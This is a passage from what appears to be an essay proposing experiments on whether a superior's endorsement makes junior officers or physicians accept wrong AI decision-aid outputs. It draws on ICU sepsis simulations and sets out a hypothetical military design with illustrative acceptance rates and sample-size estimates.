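No military or clinical experiment appears to have varied both a superior's endorsement and the AI's errors. The claim that endorsement stops juniors from objecting to wrong AI outputs is therefore inferred from studies that each test only part of it. Kahn and colleagues say that automation bias and algorithm aversion have not been tested enough for military decision aids in general, and the role of rank is especially neglected.

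Simulations of intensive care already include much of what such an experiment needs. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. An experimenter played a nurse, who asked the physician to prescribe fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested 38 physicians, about half with less than five years of experience in the specialty. Researchers could add an actor playing a consultant who has already approved the AI's dose.

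A military version could randomly assign captains to see the aid's classification alone, the same classification with a colonel's approval, or the colonel's classification with no mention of an aid. Some classifications in each group would be wrong. Suppose that captains accepted 30% of the wrong classifications from the aid alone, 50% when the colonel had approved them, and 48% when they came from the colonel alone. Acceptance of wrong classifications would then be 20 percentage points higher with the colonel's approval than with the aid alone, but only two points higher than with the colonel alone.

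The experimenters should also ask some captains for their answer in private and others in front of the colonel. If captains call the truck a launcher even in private, the colonel's approval has persuaded them, and telling them how carefully the colonel checked would help. If those asked in private call it a tanker but those asked in front of the colonel call it a launcher, the second group is avoiding the consequences of objecting, and protecting captains who object would help.

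If each captain judged one wrong classification, the experiment would need about 90 captains in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%. Detecting a difference between 48% and 50% would take nearly 10,000 in each group. A study of realistic size could therefore rule out a large contribution from the aid, but not a small one.

Hay wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, where researchers could vary soldiers' fatigue, stress and pace of work. Exercises there also have real chains of command, so a captain who contradicted a colonel would still have to work for that colonel afterwards.
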